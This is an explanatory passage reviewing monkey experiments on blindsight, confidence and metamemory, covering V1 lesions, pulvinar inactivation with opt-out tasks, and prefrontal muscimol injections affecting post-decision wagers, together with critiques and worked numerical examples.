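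Azzopardi and Cowey themselves proposed such "jitter" to explain G.Y.'s results. Yoshida and Isa's monkeys had to keep adjusting to new target frequencies, which could have made their criterion unstable too. But Yoshida and Isa left out the first 20 trials of each block, and the same procedure produced no gap with faint targets in the normal field. For jitter to explain the gap, the criterion would have to be unstable specifically for signals from the affected field.

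Michel and Lau suggest that people normally set their criterion by what they see, saying "yes" when they see something. Without a visual experience to guide them, they have to find some other way to keep their answers consistent. Jitter in the criterion would then be a consequence of the missing awareness, not a rival explanation. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues instead that patients have too little past experience with signals from the blind field to keep their criterion steady. G.Y.'s results with moving targets fit Michel and Lau's account well, but they would also fit Phillips's if G.Y. had more practice with movement in his blind field. Michel and Lau reply that nobody has shown that he did.

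### What the square had come to mean

The monkeys in the 1995 study learned their two responses with lights in the normal field only, so a signal from the affected field was new to them. It reached the cortex by another route and may have been faint or otherwise unlike ordinary vision. The monkeys had to respond to it as either a light or a blank. If it was more like a blank screen than like a flash in the normal field, "no light" was the natural response, even if the monkeys experienced something.

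Human answers also depend on the available categories. Michel and Lau cite a study by Stoerig and Barth (2001) in which patients' visual fields appeared practically full when the patients had to report being "aware" of a stimulus rather than having "seen" it. G.Y. also tried to match static displays in his normal field to what he was aware of in the blind one. Whenever a display had enough contrast for him to see anything, he rejected the match because the display looked "visual". A monkey that had learned to report visible flashes might likewise refuse to classify an experience like G.Y.'s as a flash.

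The Oxford group's later results with moving targets are compatible with this reading. Movement in the blind field often makes patients feel that something is happening, so the monkeys that touched the "no light" area may have felt something that did not count as a light.

The monkeys may also have chosen the "no light" square because it attracted their attention. Yoshida and Isa had found that monkeys without V1 on one side, when free to look around a scene, almost always look first at something conspicuous in the normal field. Cowey and Stoerig's square was conspicuous, lay in the normal field, and was absent from the localisation task. Yoshida and Isa add that the two tasks took place months apart and differed in the number of places where a light could appear.

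The rewards partly answer these worries. Touching the light in the affected field was still rewarded, so a monkey with any usable experience of the light had a reason to learn to touch it. Probe lights may have been too rare in the early experiments for the monkeys to learn this. Monkeys T and A had far more practice. After surgery, they relearned the yes-no task with targets in the normal field, then worked through long blocks in which every target was in the affected field and looking at it earned juice. They responded appropriately to changes in target frequency, which suggests that they understood the task, but they still detected fewer targets than their forced-choice performance predicted. Unfamiliarity with the signal explains a monkey's first responses more easily than it explains a gap that persists over thousands of trials.

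This practice could be one reason T and A reported about half the targets while the 1995 monkeys reported almost none. If so, the near-total denial in the original study partly resulted from training, and the smaller gap in the later study is a better estimate of how losing V1 affects detection.

### Seeing the light in one task and missing it in the other

The philosophers Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly, in *On the Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys* (2006), disputed the premise that the monkey's vision was the same in both tasks. A light that the monkey failed to see in the yes-no task might have been plainly visible to it in the localisation task. If so, neither task shows blindsight, because the monkey consciously saw the light when it located it and did not notice the light when it touched the square.

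In the localisation task, the monkey has to touch whatever flashes. When blanks are added, it also has to touch the square if nothing flashes. According to Allen-Hermanson, Mole and Kelly propose that this longer rule takes up more working memory, which focuses the monkey's attention more narrowly. They cite evidence that people who concentrate on one thing can fail to see another in full view, as in the gorilla experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999). A monkey concentrating on its normal field could miss a flash in the damaged one for the same reason.

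Mole and Kelly's step from working memory to attention is the weaker one. They support it with a study in which people tried to read names while ignoring pictures of faces. The faces distracted people more when they also had to remember a hard series of numbers. The result supports Mole and Kelly only if the longer rule makes the monkey devote more memory to the task it is attending to. If the rule is an extra burden, like the numbers, it should have made flashes at the side more distracting, and so easier to notice.

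Allen-Hermanson accepts that an experiment with two separate tasks could not by itself establish blindsight, but he finds the attention hypothesis implausible because the monkeys do not behave like patients with disorders of attention. After damage to the parietal cortex, some people can recognise one object at a time but cannot point to it. The monkeys without V1 have nearly the opposite problem. They can touch a flash in the affected field but fail to recognise fruit or a model snake there, even though a snake should attract a monkey's attention if anything does. This is good evidence against a general disorder of attention, but weaker evidence against Mole and Kelly's proposal, which needs only a temporary narrowing of attention in the harder task.

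Yoshida and Isa's control bears more directly on that proposal. They ran both tasks in the same session, with identical targets and no square in the normal field to draw the monkeys' attention. If the longer rule made animals overlook weak signals in general, they should also have missed faint targets in the normal field, but they did not. Signals from the affected field may still need more attention than other weak signals do. The two tasks were in separate blocks, so the monkeys could have attended differently in each.

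Allen-Hermanson's own solution is to have the monkey indicate with one touch both whether a shape flashed and which shape it was. A monkey with normal vision would first learn to touch a green square when a shape appears and a red square when the screen stays blank. Both squares would have an X region and an O region, and in a second stage the monkey would learn to touch the region of the green square that matches the shape. Surgeons would then remove V1 on one side. If an X then appeared in the affected field and the monkey touched the X on the red square, it would be reporting a blank while identifying the shape. If it had merely failed to notice the shape, it should choose between X and O at random.

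He proposes this without data and acknowledges a practical weakness. The monkey never learns to choose between the regions of the red square, because in training red goes with blank screens. A random choice would therefore not count against blindsight, but a matching choice would be hard to explain without it.

### Blind, or seeing badly

The remaining premise is that a monkey that responds "nothing there" to a light has no visual experience of it. In *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?*, Campion, Latto and Smith (1983) rejected the evidence for blindsight more generally, arguing that light scattering into the healthy part of the visual field, or surviving pieces of V1, could explain everything patients had done. They tested half-blind patients with different amounts of scattered and direct light, and people with normal vision using targets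 in the natural blind spot. Subjects performed well using only scattered light. Campion and colleagues concluded that behaviour alone could probably never demonstrate blindsight, and that researchers needed independent anatomical evidence.

Studies of monkeys can meet this demand better than studies of patients, because the experimenter makes the lesion. Yoshida and Isa placed their targets 10 degrees from the centre of gaze, and their brain scans indicated that the removed tissue covered the part of the visual field between 5 and 25 degrees. The surviving parts of V1 served only the very centre or the far edge of the field. They also tested both monkeys with targets in the natural blind spot of the normal field, and the monkeys could not use stray light to find them.

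Phillips (2020) makes a version of the objection that does not depend on scattered light or surviving V1. He argues that blindsight in people is degraded, unusual conscious vision, a case Michel and Lau lay out clearly in their reply. Patients sometimes admit to faint experiences, but these are so unlike normal sight that they hesitate to call them seeing, and a conservative criterion turns the hesitation into a "no". The difference between yes-no and forced-choice sensitivity need not involve awareness, since the √2 relation sometimes fails in people with normal vision and an unstable criterion could widen the gap. On this account, a single response criterion can explain the results without unconscious vision.

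Michel and Lau grant that some patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast, high-contrast movement. But a vague sense that something happened can't explain how a patient tells one stimulus from another, sometimes more than 90 per cent of the time. They point to a patient, D.B., who sometimes did better under conditions in which he acknowledged no experience.

Their strongest evidence comes from an experiment by Persaud and colleagues (2011) with G.Y. The researchers weakened the stimuli in his normal field until he discriminated equally well on both sides. He then reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials in the normal field and 3 per cent in the blind one. He placed high bets equally often for the two fields, so general caution or a dislike of losing is unlikely to explain the difference. But his bets tracked his accuracy less well in the blind field. Although he knew that he did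 well overall, he was poor at telling which answers were right. His metacognitive sensitivity was therefore lower in the blind field, while his confidence bias was about the same in both.

Phillips can reply that G.Y. applied a separate criterion to each field because his experiences in the two differed in kind. Michel and Lau answer that people with normal vision struggle to keep different criteria for different places. This is less persuasive for G.Y., who has lived with a half-blind visual field for decades. Michel and Lau also concede that matching discrimination between the fields is not enough, since G.Y. might still have detected the stimuli less well on one side.

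*The nature of blindsight* reports another result that is harder for Phillips to explain. G.Y. could respond according to a stimulus such as an arrow without being aware of it, but he performed at chance when he had to give the opposite response. Someone with even a dim experience of an arrow pointing left should be able to answer "right" when asked for the opposite direction.

Phillips treats the criterion as a decision about what to say, but Michel and Lau argue that there may also be a perceptual criterion, a level of sensory activity below which a person has no experience at all, however willing they are to report one. For example, neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire by chance, but people don't see a faint elephant when this happens. If damage to V1 leaves useful signals below that level, a patient may be blind because their perceptual criterion is strict.

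Animal experiments lend this idea some support. Michel and Lau cite one in which researchers used light to alter the activity of V1 neurons in mice on trials the animals could not predict. This shifted the animals' criterion with little effect on their sensitivity. In another, changing activity in the superior colliculus made monkeys more ready to report a target. Peters, Ro and Lau (2016) argue in *Who's afraid of response bias?* that researchers who try to eliminate every criterion effect can therefore miss something real about experience. These experiments show only that the brain can shift a criterion without a deliberate change of strategy, and they cannot show whether a signal below the criterion feels like nothing.

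### Readings that the monkey data exclude

The results from monkeys T and A rule out scattered light, spared cortex, and a fixed criterion applied to an otherwise adequate signal. Ordinary faint vision is also a poor explanation, at least for monkey A, whose faint targets were about as hard to locate as those in the affected field. The 1995 experiment supports weaker conclusions, because its "no light" responses may have reflected blindness, a conspicuous square, or training with normal-field lights in proportions that nobody can now determine.

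An unstable criterion for the affected field, a difference in attention between the tasks, and degraded vision all remain possible explanations, though Phillips's version of the last requires a reluctance to report that these two monkeys did not show. Yoshida and Isa leave open two interpretations of the targets that the monkeys did report. The monkeys may have guessed better than chance without any awareness, or they may have had the bare feeling that something was happening. Yoshida and Isa lean towards a complete absence of awareness because their targets did not move and G.Y.'s gap in sensitivity appeared only with static targets, but this extrapolates from one man to two monkeys.

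They also suspect that the monkeys lacked confidence in what they detected in the affected field. They write that testing this would require adding a separate confidence judgement to the yes-no task.

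## Pulvinar inactivation and the choice to opt out

Yoshida and Isa suspected that their monkeys lacked confidence in what they saw. Testing this requires a visual task that lets a monkey report uncertainty. Two years earlier, Komura, Nikkuni and colleagues (2013) had used such a task with two macaques whose V1 was intact, in *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*. They asked whether the pulvinar, the thalamic nucleus that may carry visual signals past a damaged V1, also matters to confidence when vision is normal.

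The monkeys watched moving dots and judged the motion of those in a cued colour, answering by hand with a choice between two bars. Some displays were clear and others ambiguous. On some trials, a third bar also appeared that always gave a small reward, so a monkey unsure of the motion could take this opt-out instead of risking an error. The monkeys judged what they were seeing and did not have to recognise anything from earlier, so the experiment tested confidence in perception, not in memory.

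### Confidence as a distance

Komura and colleagues recorded from neurons in the pulvinar and found responses that weakened as the display became more ambiguous. Most of these responses did not depend on which direction the monkey perceived. In the task that let the monkey opt out, the responses were also weaker when it did.

A simple model describes what such neurons might encode. Let *s* be the value that the monkey's brain gives the stimulus on a scale between the two categories, and *b* the boundary where one category ends and the other begins. The monkey's answer depends on which side of the boundary *s* falls, and its confidence is how far away it falls:

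confidence = |*s* − *b*|

For example, suppose the boundary is at 0 and a certain display produces values of *s* that average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 because of noise in the brain. The monkey is right whenever *s* is above 0, which is 84 per cent of the time. The distance from the boundary averages 1.29 when the monkey is right and 0.53 when it is wrong, even though the display is the same. A monkey that opts out whenever the distance is small will therefore avoid many of its errors. Because *s* provides both the answer and the confidence, the monkey does not need to make a second judgement about its first one.

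The model also shows how confidence could change while performance does not. Halving every value of *s* − *b* halves its distance from the boundary but never moves it to the other side, so the monkey would give the same answers with less confidence in each.

### Silencing the pulvinar and its neighbour

The recordings show only that pulvinar activity correlates with opting out. To find out whether it affects the choice, Komura and colleagues injected muscimol into the pulvinar. In the two-choice task, the injection did not significantly change how well the monkeys categorised the motion. In the opt-out task, they chose the third bar more often, but only when the dots appeared in the half of the visual field opposite the injection.

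The drug increased escapes only when the dots appeared in one half of the visual field. A monkey that was tired, less thirsty or generally less willing to gamble should have escaped more often wherever the dots appeared, so the drug must have changed how the monkey dealt with stimuli on that side.

Komura and colleagues also injected muscimol into the neighbouring lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay from the eyes to V1. These injections impaired both categorisation and behaviour in the opt-out task, so the categorisation task was hard enough to reveal a loss of vision. The pulvinar injections therefore probably did not work by cutting off visual input or by leaking into the geniculate nucleus, since either should have made categorisation worse.

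The pulvinar injections could have caused a small visual loss that went undetected, but it would explain little of the rise in opt-outs. In the invented example, suppose the monkey opts out whenever the distance is below 0.5, which happens on 24 per cent of trials. Weakening the stimulus by a tenth then lowers accuracy from 84 to 82 per cent and raises opt-outs to 26 per cent. If poorer vision were the only cause, any substantial rise in opt-outs should come with a noticeable drop in accuracy.

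The geniculate injections help show why the pulvinar result is odd. A monkey that sees less well should opt out more often, because it is less likely to earn the larger reward. After the pulvinar injections, however, the monkeys chose the small reward more often even though they categorised the dots about as well as before. The geniculate injections do not complete a double dissociation, which would require a manipulation that impaired categorisation and spared the opt-out.

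### Lower confidence or a higher threshold

The monkeys may have declined more tests because they were less sure, or because they wanted to be surer before taking one. Komura and colleagues concede that a raised confidence threshold makes similar predictions. In the distance model, the two explanations can be impossible to tell apart. If the drug halves the confidence signal and the threshold stays at 0.5, the monkey opts out whenever the distance is below 1, just as it would if the signal were unchanged and the threshold rose to 1.

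Komura and colleagues prefer the explanation that confidence was reduced. Their recordings are its main support. Muscimol silenced an area where activity had risen and fallen with the clarity of the stimulus, so it is reasonable to think the drug weakened a signal about certainty. But that activity could also represent how strongly the stimulus attracts attention. The restriction of the effect to one half of the visual field doesn't settle the matter either, because a monkey might apply a stricter threshold to one side, much as Phillips suggests G.Y. applied a separate criterion to his blind field.

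Whichever explanation is right, a change in how often a monkey opts out is a change in confidence bias, which is separate from metacognitive sensitivity. A monkey could decline more tests and still decline mostly those it would have failed. The table continues the invented example and shows how different drug effects would look. In every row the monkey gets 84 per cent of compulsory tests right.

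| Effect of the drug | Tests declined | Accuracy on tests taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 91% |
| Halves the confidence signal | 48% | 96% |
| Doubles the threshold | 48% | 96% |
| Adds opt-outs at random | 48% | 91% |
| Makes all opt-outs random | 48% | 84% |

The last four rows have the same share of declined tests and differ only in accuracy on the tests taken. If the drug only shifts the bias, the monkey becomes choosier and its accuracy on those tests rises. If the drug destroys the link between confidence and accuracy, the monkey does no better on tests it chooses than on tests it has to take.

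Experimenters already use this comparison to check that an opt-out measures confidence. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, two monkeys judged which way dots were moving, and on a random half of the trials they could instead take a smaller, guaranteed reward. They were more accurate when they declined this option than when it was not available.

Komura and colleagues report that inactivating the pulvinar made monkeys opt out more often but left their categorisation unchanged. This looks more like the animal with lowered confidence in the earlier example than the one with the lost link, and it does not establish a loss of metacognitive sensitivity. To show a lost link, the experimenters would need to find that opt-outs no longer separated likely successes from likely errors. If the silenced neurons supplied the whole confidence signal, the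 monkeys should also have opted out about as often on clear displays as on ambiguous ones.

The monkeys opted out by choosing a third bar instead of one of the two answers. Response competition could therefore also have produced some of the opt-outs, if the drug weakened the tendency to choose either answer.

### A bias against one side of space

Many studies connect the pulvinar to attention and to choosing between locations. People with damage to it can develop spatial neglect, a tendency to ignore things on one side even though they are not blind there. In *Pulvinar inactivation disrupts selection of movement plans* (2010), Wilke, Turchi and colleagues produced a similar syndrome in macaques by silencing the dorsal pulvinar on one side. This upper part of the nucleus has two-way connections with the parietal and prefrontal cortex. The monkeys chose fewer targets on the opposite side, explored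 that side less and used their limbs differently when retrieving objects. Neither a visual field defect nor a basic motor deficit could explain these changes.

This suggests an alternative explanation for Komura and colleagues' result. The drug might have made anything in the opposite half of the visual field less attractive or less important to the monkey. Escaping more often would then be a mild form of neglect and would not require a mechanism specific to confidence.

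Wilke, Kagan and Andersen (2013), in *Effects of Pulvinar Inactivation on Spatial Decision-making between Equal and Asymmetric Reward*, tested whether such a bias arises because the animal fails to notice the stimulus. Their two monkeys saw one or two small squares for 200 milliseconds, waited five seconds, and then looked towards where a square had been. When two squares appeared, one on each side, the monkey could choose either. The experimenters silenced the left dorsal pulvinar with a drug that acts on the same kind of receptor as muscimol.

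When both squares signalled the same reward, the share of choices to the right fell from 78 to 42 per cent in one monkey and from 31 to 5 per cent in the other. But when the colour of the right-hand square signalled three times the reward of the left-hand one, the monkeys still chose it on 79 and 96 per cent of trials. They could not have used its colour without seeing it. Making a square brighter helped less. In sessions that included both kinds of trial, one monkey chose the right-hand square 70 per cent of the time when it signalled a larger reward, but only 40 per cent when it was merely brighter.

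The monkeys were only slightly impaired at remembering and looking towards single targets on the right, though they took longer to start moving. Wilke and colleagues interpret the bias as a problem with the intention to move, but they can't rule out that the monkeys occasionally failed to perceive one of two squares. The monkeys had to remember the locations, but the experiment didn't measure how confident they were in their memory.

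The neglect account and the confidence account both predict the effect of the larger reward. A monkey that doubts its answer should still take the test if the reward is big enough, because a larger reward makes the test worth taking at a lower chance of being right. Increasing the reward for a correct answer in Komura and colleagues' task would therefore not show which account is right.

### Discrimination without a perceptual deficit

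The monkeys' intact categorisation appears to count against the neglect account, since an animal that ignores a stimulus should also be worse at judging it. *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit* (Kaduk, Wilke and Kagan, 2024) weakens this objection. The experiment combined a difficult colour judgement with a choice between locations. Two macaques had to look at a red dot and ignore yellow or orange ones. If no dot was red, they were rewarded for keeping their eyes on the centre. Orange was hard to tell from red, and yellow was easy. Each monkey completed seven sessions with the dorsal pulvinar silenced on one side and seven control sessions.

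If the drug made red harder to distinguish from orange, a monkey should pick fewer red dots and more orange ones on the affected side, and d′ should fall. If it only discouraged choices on that side, the monkey should pick fewer dots of either colour there, which would shift its criterion but leave d′ unchanged.

The results mostly matched a shift in criterion. When two dots of the same colour appeared, one on each side, both monkeys chose fewer red dots on the affected side. They also chose fewer orange dots there, though this decline was reliable in only one monkey. The criterion moved away from the affected side in both monkeys, and d′ for the difficult colour did not reliably change. Even when the only red dot was on the affected side, the monkeys chose it less often and missed rewards as a result.

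With yellow dots, however, d′ fell on the affected side in several conditions. Kaduk and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect, a pattern they had simulated. Because the monkeys already hardly ever chose a yellow dot, they could only lose correct choices. One monkey's d′ also fell on both sides when a red dot appeared opposite a yellow or orange one. Kaduk and colleagues suggest that this animal normally compared the two dots and that the drug disrupted the comparison. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately, so the claim that perception was spared is less secure for this monkey.

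The experimenters had also chosen each animal's dose partly because it produced a bias between two red dots, so the bias on those trials was expected. The preserved d′ and the bias with other displays are more informative, because the experimenters had not chosen the dose to produce them.

This experiment shows that silencing the dorsal pulvinar can change which stimuli a monkey selects while leaving its ability to discriminate them largely intact. So the unchanged categorisation in Komura and colleagues' study does not rule out a spatial bias. Kaduk and colleagues describe Komura and colleagues' study as another case of dorsal pulvinar inactivation, but point out that it differed in two ways. The dots the monkeys judged had no competing stimulus on the other side, and the monkeys answered with a hand movement that was not directed towards the dots.

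A simple reluctance to look or reach towards one side therefore cannot explain the extra opt-outs. For the neglect account to hold, the drug must have weakened the influence of the stimulus itself, whatever movement the monkey used to answer. Competition also matters less than this account might suggest. According to Kaduk and colleagues, an earlier study of one macaque found that silencing the lateral pulvinar increased errors when a distractor appeared on the opposite side from the target, but not when both were on the same side. In their own experiment, the criterion for single dots clearly shifted in only one of the two monkeys. On those trials the alternative was to keep looking at the centre, which is somewhat like declining to commit to the stimulus.

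Kaduk and colleagues did not measure confidence. They say that lower confidence about stimuli on one side could have caused the bias they found, or that the bias could lower confidence. An opt-out does not separate these possibilities well, because the monkey uses the same response to decline a stimulus it is unsure about and one it is only weakly drawn to. A post-decision wager would be more informative, because the monkey would have to categorise the dots on every trial and could then bet at a location unrelated to where the dots had appeared.

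## Prefrontal inactivation and bets on memory

In the 2017 experiment by Miyamoto and colleagues, two macaques made post-decision wagers on whether they had correctly recognised a picture from a few seconds earlier. The results therefore concern metamemory, the monitoring of one's own memory, and do not directly confirm or contradict the pulvinar findings about perception.

### Four pictures and a bet

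A trial began when the monkey pulled a joystick. Four pictures of objects then appeared one after another in the centre of a screen, each for 0.7 seconds, with half-second gaps. After a delay of 3.5 to 5.5 seconds, a test picture appeared on one side of the screen and a fixed "not seen" symbol on the other. The monkey had to push the joystick towards the test picture if it came from the list, as it did on half the trials, and towards the symbol if it did not. The monkey got no juice or feedback at this stage.

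After a four-second break, the monkey pulled the joystick again and soon saw a pink and a green target, one for each bet. Their positions varied at random, so the monkey could not plan the betting movement while still answering.

The juice payoffs were those given earlier, with 0.8 millilitres for a winning high bet by monkey E and 1.1 for one by monkey O. A monkey could earn more juice by judging each answer separately than by always making the same bet. If monkey E was right on 70 per cent of trials, for example, it would average 0.57 millilitres per trial by always betting low, 0.56 by always betting high, and 0.71 by betting high only when it was right.

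The monkeys recognised the first and last pictures on the list better than the two in between, and they responded fastest to the last one. Miyamoto and colleagues took the faster responses as a sign that memory for the last picture works differently, so they analysed that picture separately. They call memories of the first three pictures "remote" and memories of the last one "recent", although the first picture disappeared only 3.6 seconds before the last one.

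Before any injections, both animals bet high more often after correct answers than after errors. Recognition was reliably better on high-bet than low-bet trials for the first picture, the last picture and unseen pictures, but not for the second and third. The confidence score for "remote" pictures may therefore mostly reflect the first picture.

### Choosing the two areas

To choose which areas to silence, Miyamoto and colleagues scanned the monkeys' whole brains during the task with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. They compared brain activity at the moment when the monkey was choosing between the picture and the symbol, on trials that ended in a high bet and trials that ended in a low one. For pictures from the list, they used only correct answers, so the two sets of trials differed in the bet but not in performance.

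For the earlier pictures, high bets went with more activity on both sides of the upper prefrontal cortex, including a spot in area 9 near its border with area 9/46d. For the last picture, the activity linked to high bets was further back, in area 6, at the front of the supplementary eye field. This region helps control eye movements, and Middlebrooks and Sommer had already linked its neurons to monkeys' bets on what they saw.

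In the second step, Miyamoto and colleagues looked for regions where activity predicted how well the bets tracked accuracy. In area 9, the difference in activity between high and low bets was larger in sessions with a higher φ for the earlier pictures (a correlation of 0.48). In area 6, the same was true for the last picture, though the correlation of 0.38 only just reached statistical significance. Neither area's activity predicted φ for the other kind of picture, and activity in the other regions that had responded to high bets didn't predict φ for either kind. When the researchers analyzed each monkey separately, only one area passed both steps in each, area 9 in monkey O and area 6 in monkey E. However, they found no reliable difference between the animals, and injected both areas in both monkeys.

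### What the injections changed

Each area received muscimol on both sides of the brain in nine sessions, five with monkey E and four with monkey O. The monkeys did the task before and after the injection, and the experimenters compared φ between the two blocks for each kind of picture.

| Area silenced | Bets on earlier pictures | Bets on last picture | Bets on unseen pictures | Recognition (d′) |
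|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 9 | Worse, t(8) = −6.29, P = 0.0014 | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Area 6 | No reliable change | Worse, t(8) = −3.52, P = 0.046 | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The t value is the average change in φ divided by its standard error, so after area 9 injections φ for earlier pictures fell by more than six standard errors. Finding one reliable change and one unreliable change does not prove that the two differ, so Miyamoto and colleagues also tested whether the effect on the bets depended on which area they had silenced and which kind of picture the monkey was judging. It did (P = 0.007), and the pattern held when they subtracted d′ from meta-d′ to allow for the monkeys' performance on the memory test (P = 0.039). This check matters because φ can also fall when an animal simply bets high less often.

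Saline had no reliable effect on the bets. Muscimol did not reliably change recognition. The average changes in d′ were all less than 0.77 standard errors from zero, and the monkeys still remembered the first and last pictures better than the third.

These results look more like the lost link in the earlier example than like lowered confidence. They also rule out the simplest alternative explanations, such as the monkeys being tired, full of juice or confused about the coloured targets. Any of these should have made their bets worse on every kind of picture, but after area 9 injections their bets still tracked their accuracy on the last picture and on unseen ones.

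φ can fall because the monkeys bet low more often after correct answers, bet high more often after errors, or both, so a fall does not mean that they denied knowing. The phrase "perform correctly but report not knowing" therefore fits these animals less well than it fits Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys, which consistently gave the "no light" response.

The double dissociation that Miyamoto and colleagues describe is between two kinds of metamemory. Silencing area 9 impaired bets on earlier pictures and spared bets on the last one, while silencing area 6 did the opposite. The dissociation between metamemory and memory is single, because both injections impaired some bets and spared recognition, and neither impaired recognition while leaving the bets as accurate as before. The experiment is therefore better evidence that confidence in different memories depends on different areas than that confidence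 and memory are separate systems.

Recognising a picture is also only one use of memory. Miyamoto and colleagues cite earlier work by Michael Petrides, in which lesions to a larger region that includes area 9 impaired monkeys' memory for the order of items in a series. The monkeys with silenced areas could still recognise pictures they had seen, but they might have done worse on a test of order.

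### About eight trials on the last picture

Half of the 60 or so trials before each injection, and half of those after it, used a picture from the list. If the experimenters tested the four list positions equally often, each block had only seven or eight trials with the last picture, about 22 with the three earlier pictures combined, and 30 with unseen ones.

With so few trials, a single bet can change φ a lot. Suppose a monkey recognises the last picture on six of eight trials, bets high on four of those six and bets low on both errors. Its φ is 0.58. If it bets high on one of the errors instead, φ drops to 0.15. In the earlier example with 60 trials, one such bet lowered φ by only 0.06. If the monkey makes no errors on the eight trials, or places the same bet on all of them, φ cannot be calculated.

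Averaging over nine sessions helps a good deal, because it gives nearly 70 trials on the last picture before the injections and as many after. Still, the area 6 result depends on the noisiest of the three scores and only just reached significance, whereas the area 9 result comes from about three times as many trials and is much larger relative to its uncertainty. The evidence that recognition of the last picture was unaffected also comes from the few trials on that picture.

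Monkeys' bets can also change over a session without any drug. On days without an injection, monkey E's φ for the last picture fell by an average of 0.20 between the two blocks, while its φ for the earlier pictures rose by 0.07. Monkey O's φ values changed by 0.04 or less. Miyamoto and colleagues subtracted these average changes from the muscimol results, which is reasonable because the drug did not cause them.

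They add that the overall pattern was equally reliable without the subtraction. This is to be expected, because they subtracted the same amounts from the sessions for both areas, so the comparison between the areas could not change. The findings for each area alone do depend on the subtraction. By their figures, it widened the gap between earlier and last pictures by about 0.17 after area 9 injections and narrowed the corresponding gap by the same amount after area 6 injections. The subtraction therefore made it easier to show that silencing area 9 spared bets on the last picture, and harder to show that silencing area 6 impaired them.

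The study also tested only two monkeys. In monkey O, the effect of the injection depended on the area and the kind of picture (P = 0.02). In monkey E, this pattern was not statistically reliable (P = 0.10), although the two monkeys did not differ reliably from each other. That is unsurprising with four or five sessions per area in each monkey. The main tests treat each session as a separate observation, so they show that the effects would probably recur in further sessions with these two monkeys, but they are much weaker evidence about whether other macaques would show them.

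### Reward, attention and response time

A high bet usually leads to more juice, so the activity in areas 9 and 6 might have reflected expectation of a reward rather than confidence in a memory. Miyamoto and colleagues reply that they measured it while the monkey was taking the memory test, well before the reward. Two structures that respond to reward, the ventral tegmental area and the amygdala, were more active with high bets during the betting stage but not during the memory test. The areas associated with high bets on pictures from the list also hardly overlapped with those for unseen pictures, although the payoffs were the same.

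The injections are better evidence against this objection than the scans are. If area 9 signalled expected juice, silencing it should also have disturbed the monkeys' bets on the last picture and on unseen pictures, and it did not. The scans might also have picked up the strength of the memory itself, since a monkey probably remembers a picture more strongly when it is right and bets high than when it is right and bets low. But if the silenced areas had supplied that memory, recognition should have got worse, and it did not.

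Attention is harder to rule out as an explanation for the scan results. The monkeys chose between a picture and an abstract symbol, and they might have paid more attention to one of them on trials when they later bet high. Miyamoto and colleagues found that neither monkey's bets depended reliably on whether it had chosen the picture or the symbol. They also found that activity in area 9/46v, a prefrontal area known for its role in attention, differed between earlier pictures and the last one, which they take as evidence that attention alone does not explain the signals.

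This second reply is not very convincing. Area 9/46v, an attention area, responded more strongly to high bets on earlier pictures than to high bets on the last one, just as area 9 did, so the comparison does little to show that area 9 is doing something else. Remembering an earlier picture may demand more attention. The injections are again stronger evidence, because a monkey that paid less attention to the memory test should have made more errors on it, and one that paid less attention to the betting targets should have bet worse on everything.

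The third worry is that the monkeys bet low whenever they had been slow to answer. The response times described earlier are evidence against this, but they came from sessions before the injection experiments. The monkeys might have started to rely on their response times once the drug had taken away their usual information. However, that would have improved their bets and made the impairment look smaller.

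### Confidence that a picture is new

Neither injection impaired bets on unseen pictures, so confidence about those must depend on something else. One clue comes from the 2017 scans, in which high bets on unseen pictures went with activity mainly in the parietal cortex and, more weakly, in area 10, the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. The signal in area 10 was too weak to pass the statistical threshold for a whole-brain search.

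The group followed up in 2018 with the same kind of task. According to Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Neuroscience and the Awareness of Ignorance*, only activity in area 10 predicted how well the monkeys' bets tracked their accuracy on unseen pictures. When the researchers silenced area 10 on both sides with muscimol, bets on unseen pictures got worse, but bets on pictures from the list did not. The monkeys could still tell unseen pictures from seen ones. Juntendo University (2018), where several of the researchers worked, adds that they used saline injections as a control and that muscimol acts within a few millimetres of the injection point.

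The area 10 result adds a third area to the pattern within metamemory. The dissociation between memory and metamemory is still single, because silencing area 10 also left recognition intact. Both studies came from the same group and used the same kind of task, so the 2018 study extends the 2017 result but does not independently replicate it.

Researchers at Juntendo University suggest that confidence about unseen pictures may need its own area because establishing that something did not happen takes a more comprehensive search of memory. When a monkey recognises a picture, its confidence can depend on how strong the memory is. When nothing comes to mind, either the picture was not on the list or the monkey has forgotten it. To tell how likely it is to be right, the monkey needs some idea of whether it would have remembered the picture had it been there. Similarly, a person can be sure they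 have never eaten snails, because they would remember it, but may be much less sure that they have never eaten a certain brand of biscuit.

In a simpler account, which involves no such search, every test picture produces some feeling of familiarity, and the monkey answers "seen" when that feeling exceeds a boundary. Confidence could then be the distance from the boundary on either side, as in the model of pulvinar responses in the previous section, so a very unfamiliar picture would lead to a confident "not seen". But if a single area measured this distance for all pictures, silencing it should impair both kinds of bet. To explain the results under this account, we would have to assume that separate areas measure the distance on each side of the boundary, or that area 10 matters for some other feature of the trials with unseen pictures. On those trials, for example, the correct answer was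 always the same abstract symbol, whereas on the others it was a picture.

The 2018 experiment is about confidence that something is absent, which is different from reporting "I don't know". A monkey that correctly answers "not seen" and bets high knows that the picture was not on the list and is confident that it knows. Awareness of ignorance, in the sense of realising that one does not have the answer, would be a low bet after an error, and the monkey can make that kind of error on pictures from the list as well. The University of Tokyo's *Neural origins of 'awareness of ignorance'* (2018) is therefore misleading when it compares the finding to Socrates' remark that he knew that he knew nothing.

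In the 2017 experiment, the monkeys had to judge whether a picture had been on the latest list, and "unseen" meant only that it had not. They had probably seen most of the "unseen" pictures many times, because the pictures came from a stock of 1,000, each used in only one trial per day but reused on other days. If the 2018 study used pictures in the same way, it mainly tested whether the monkeys remembered when they had seen a picture, rather than whether they could tell that it was completely new.

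### Slower bets and the parietal cortex

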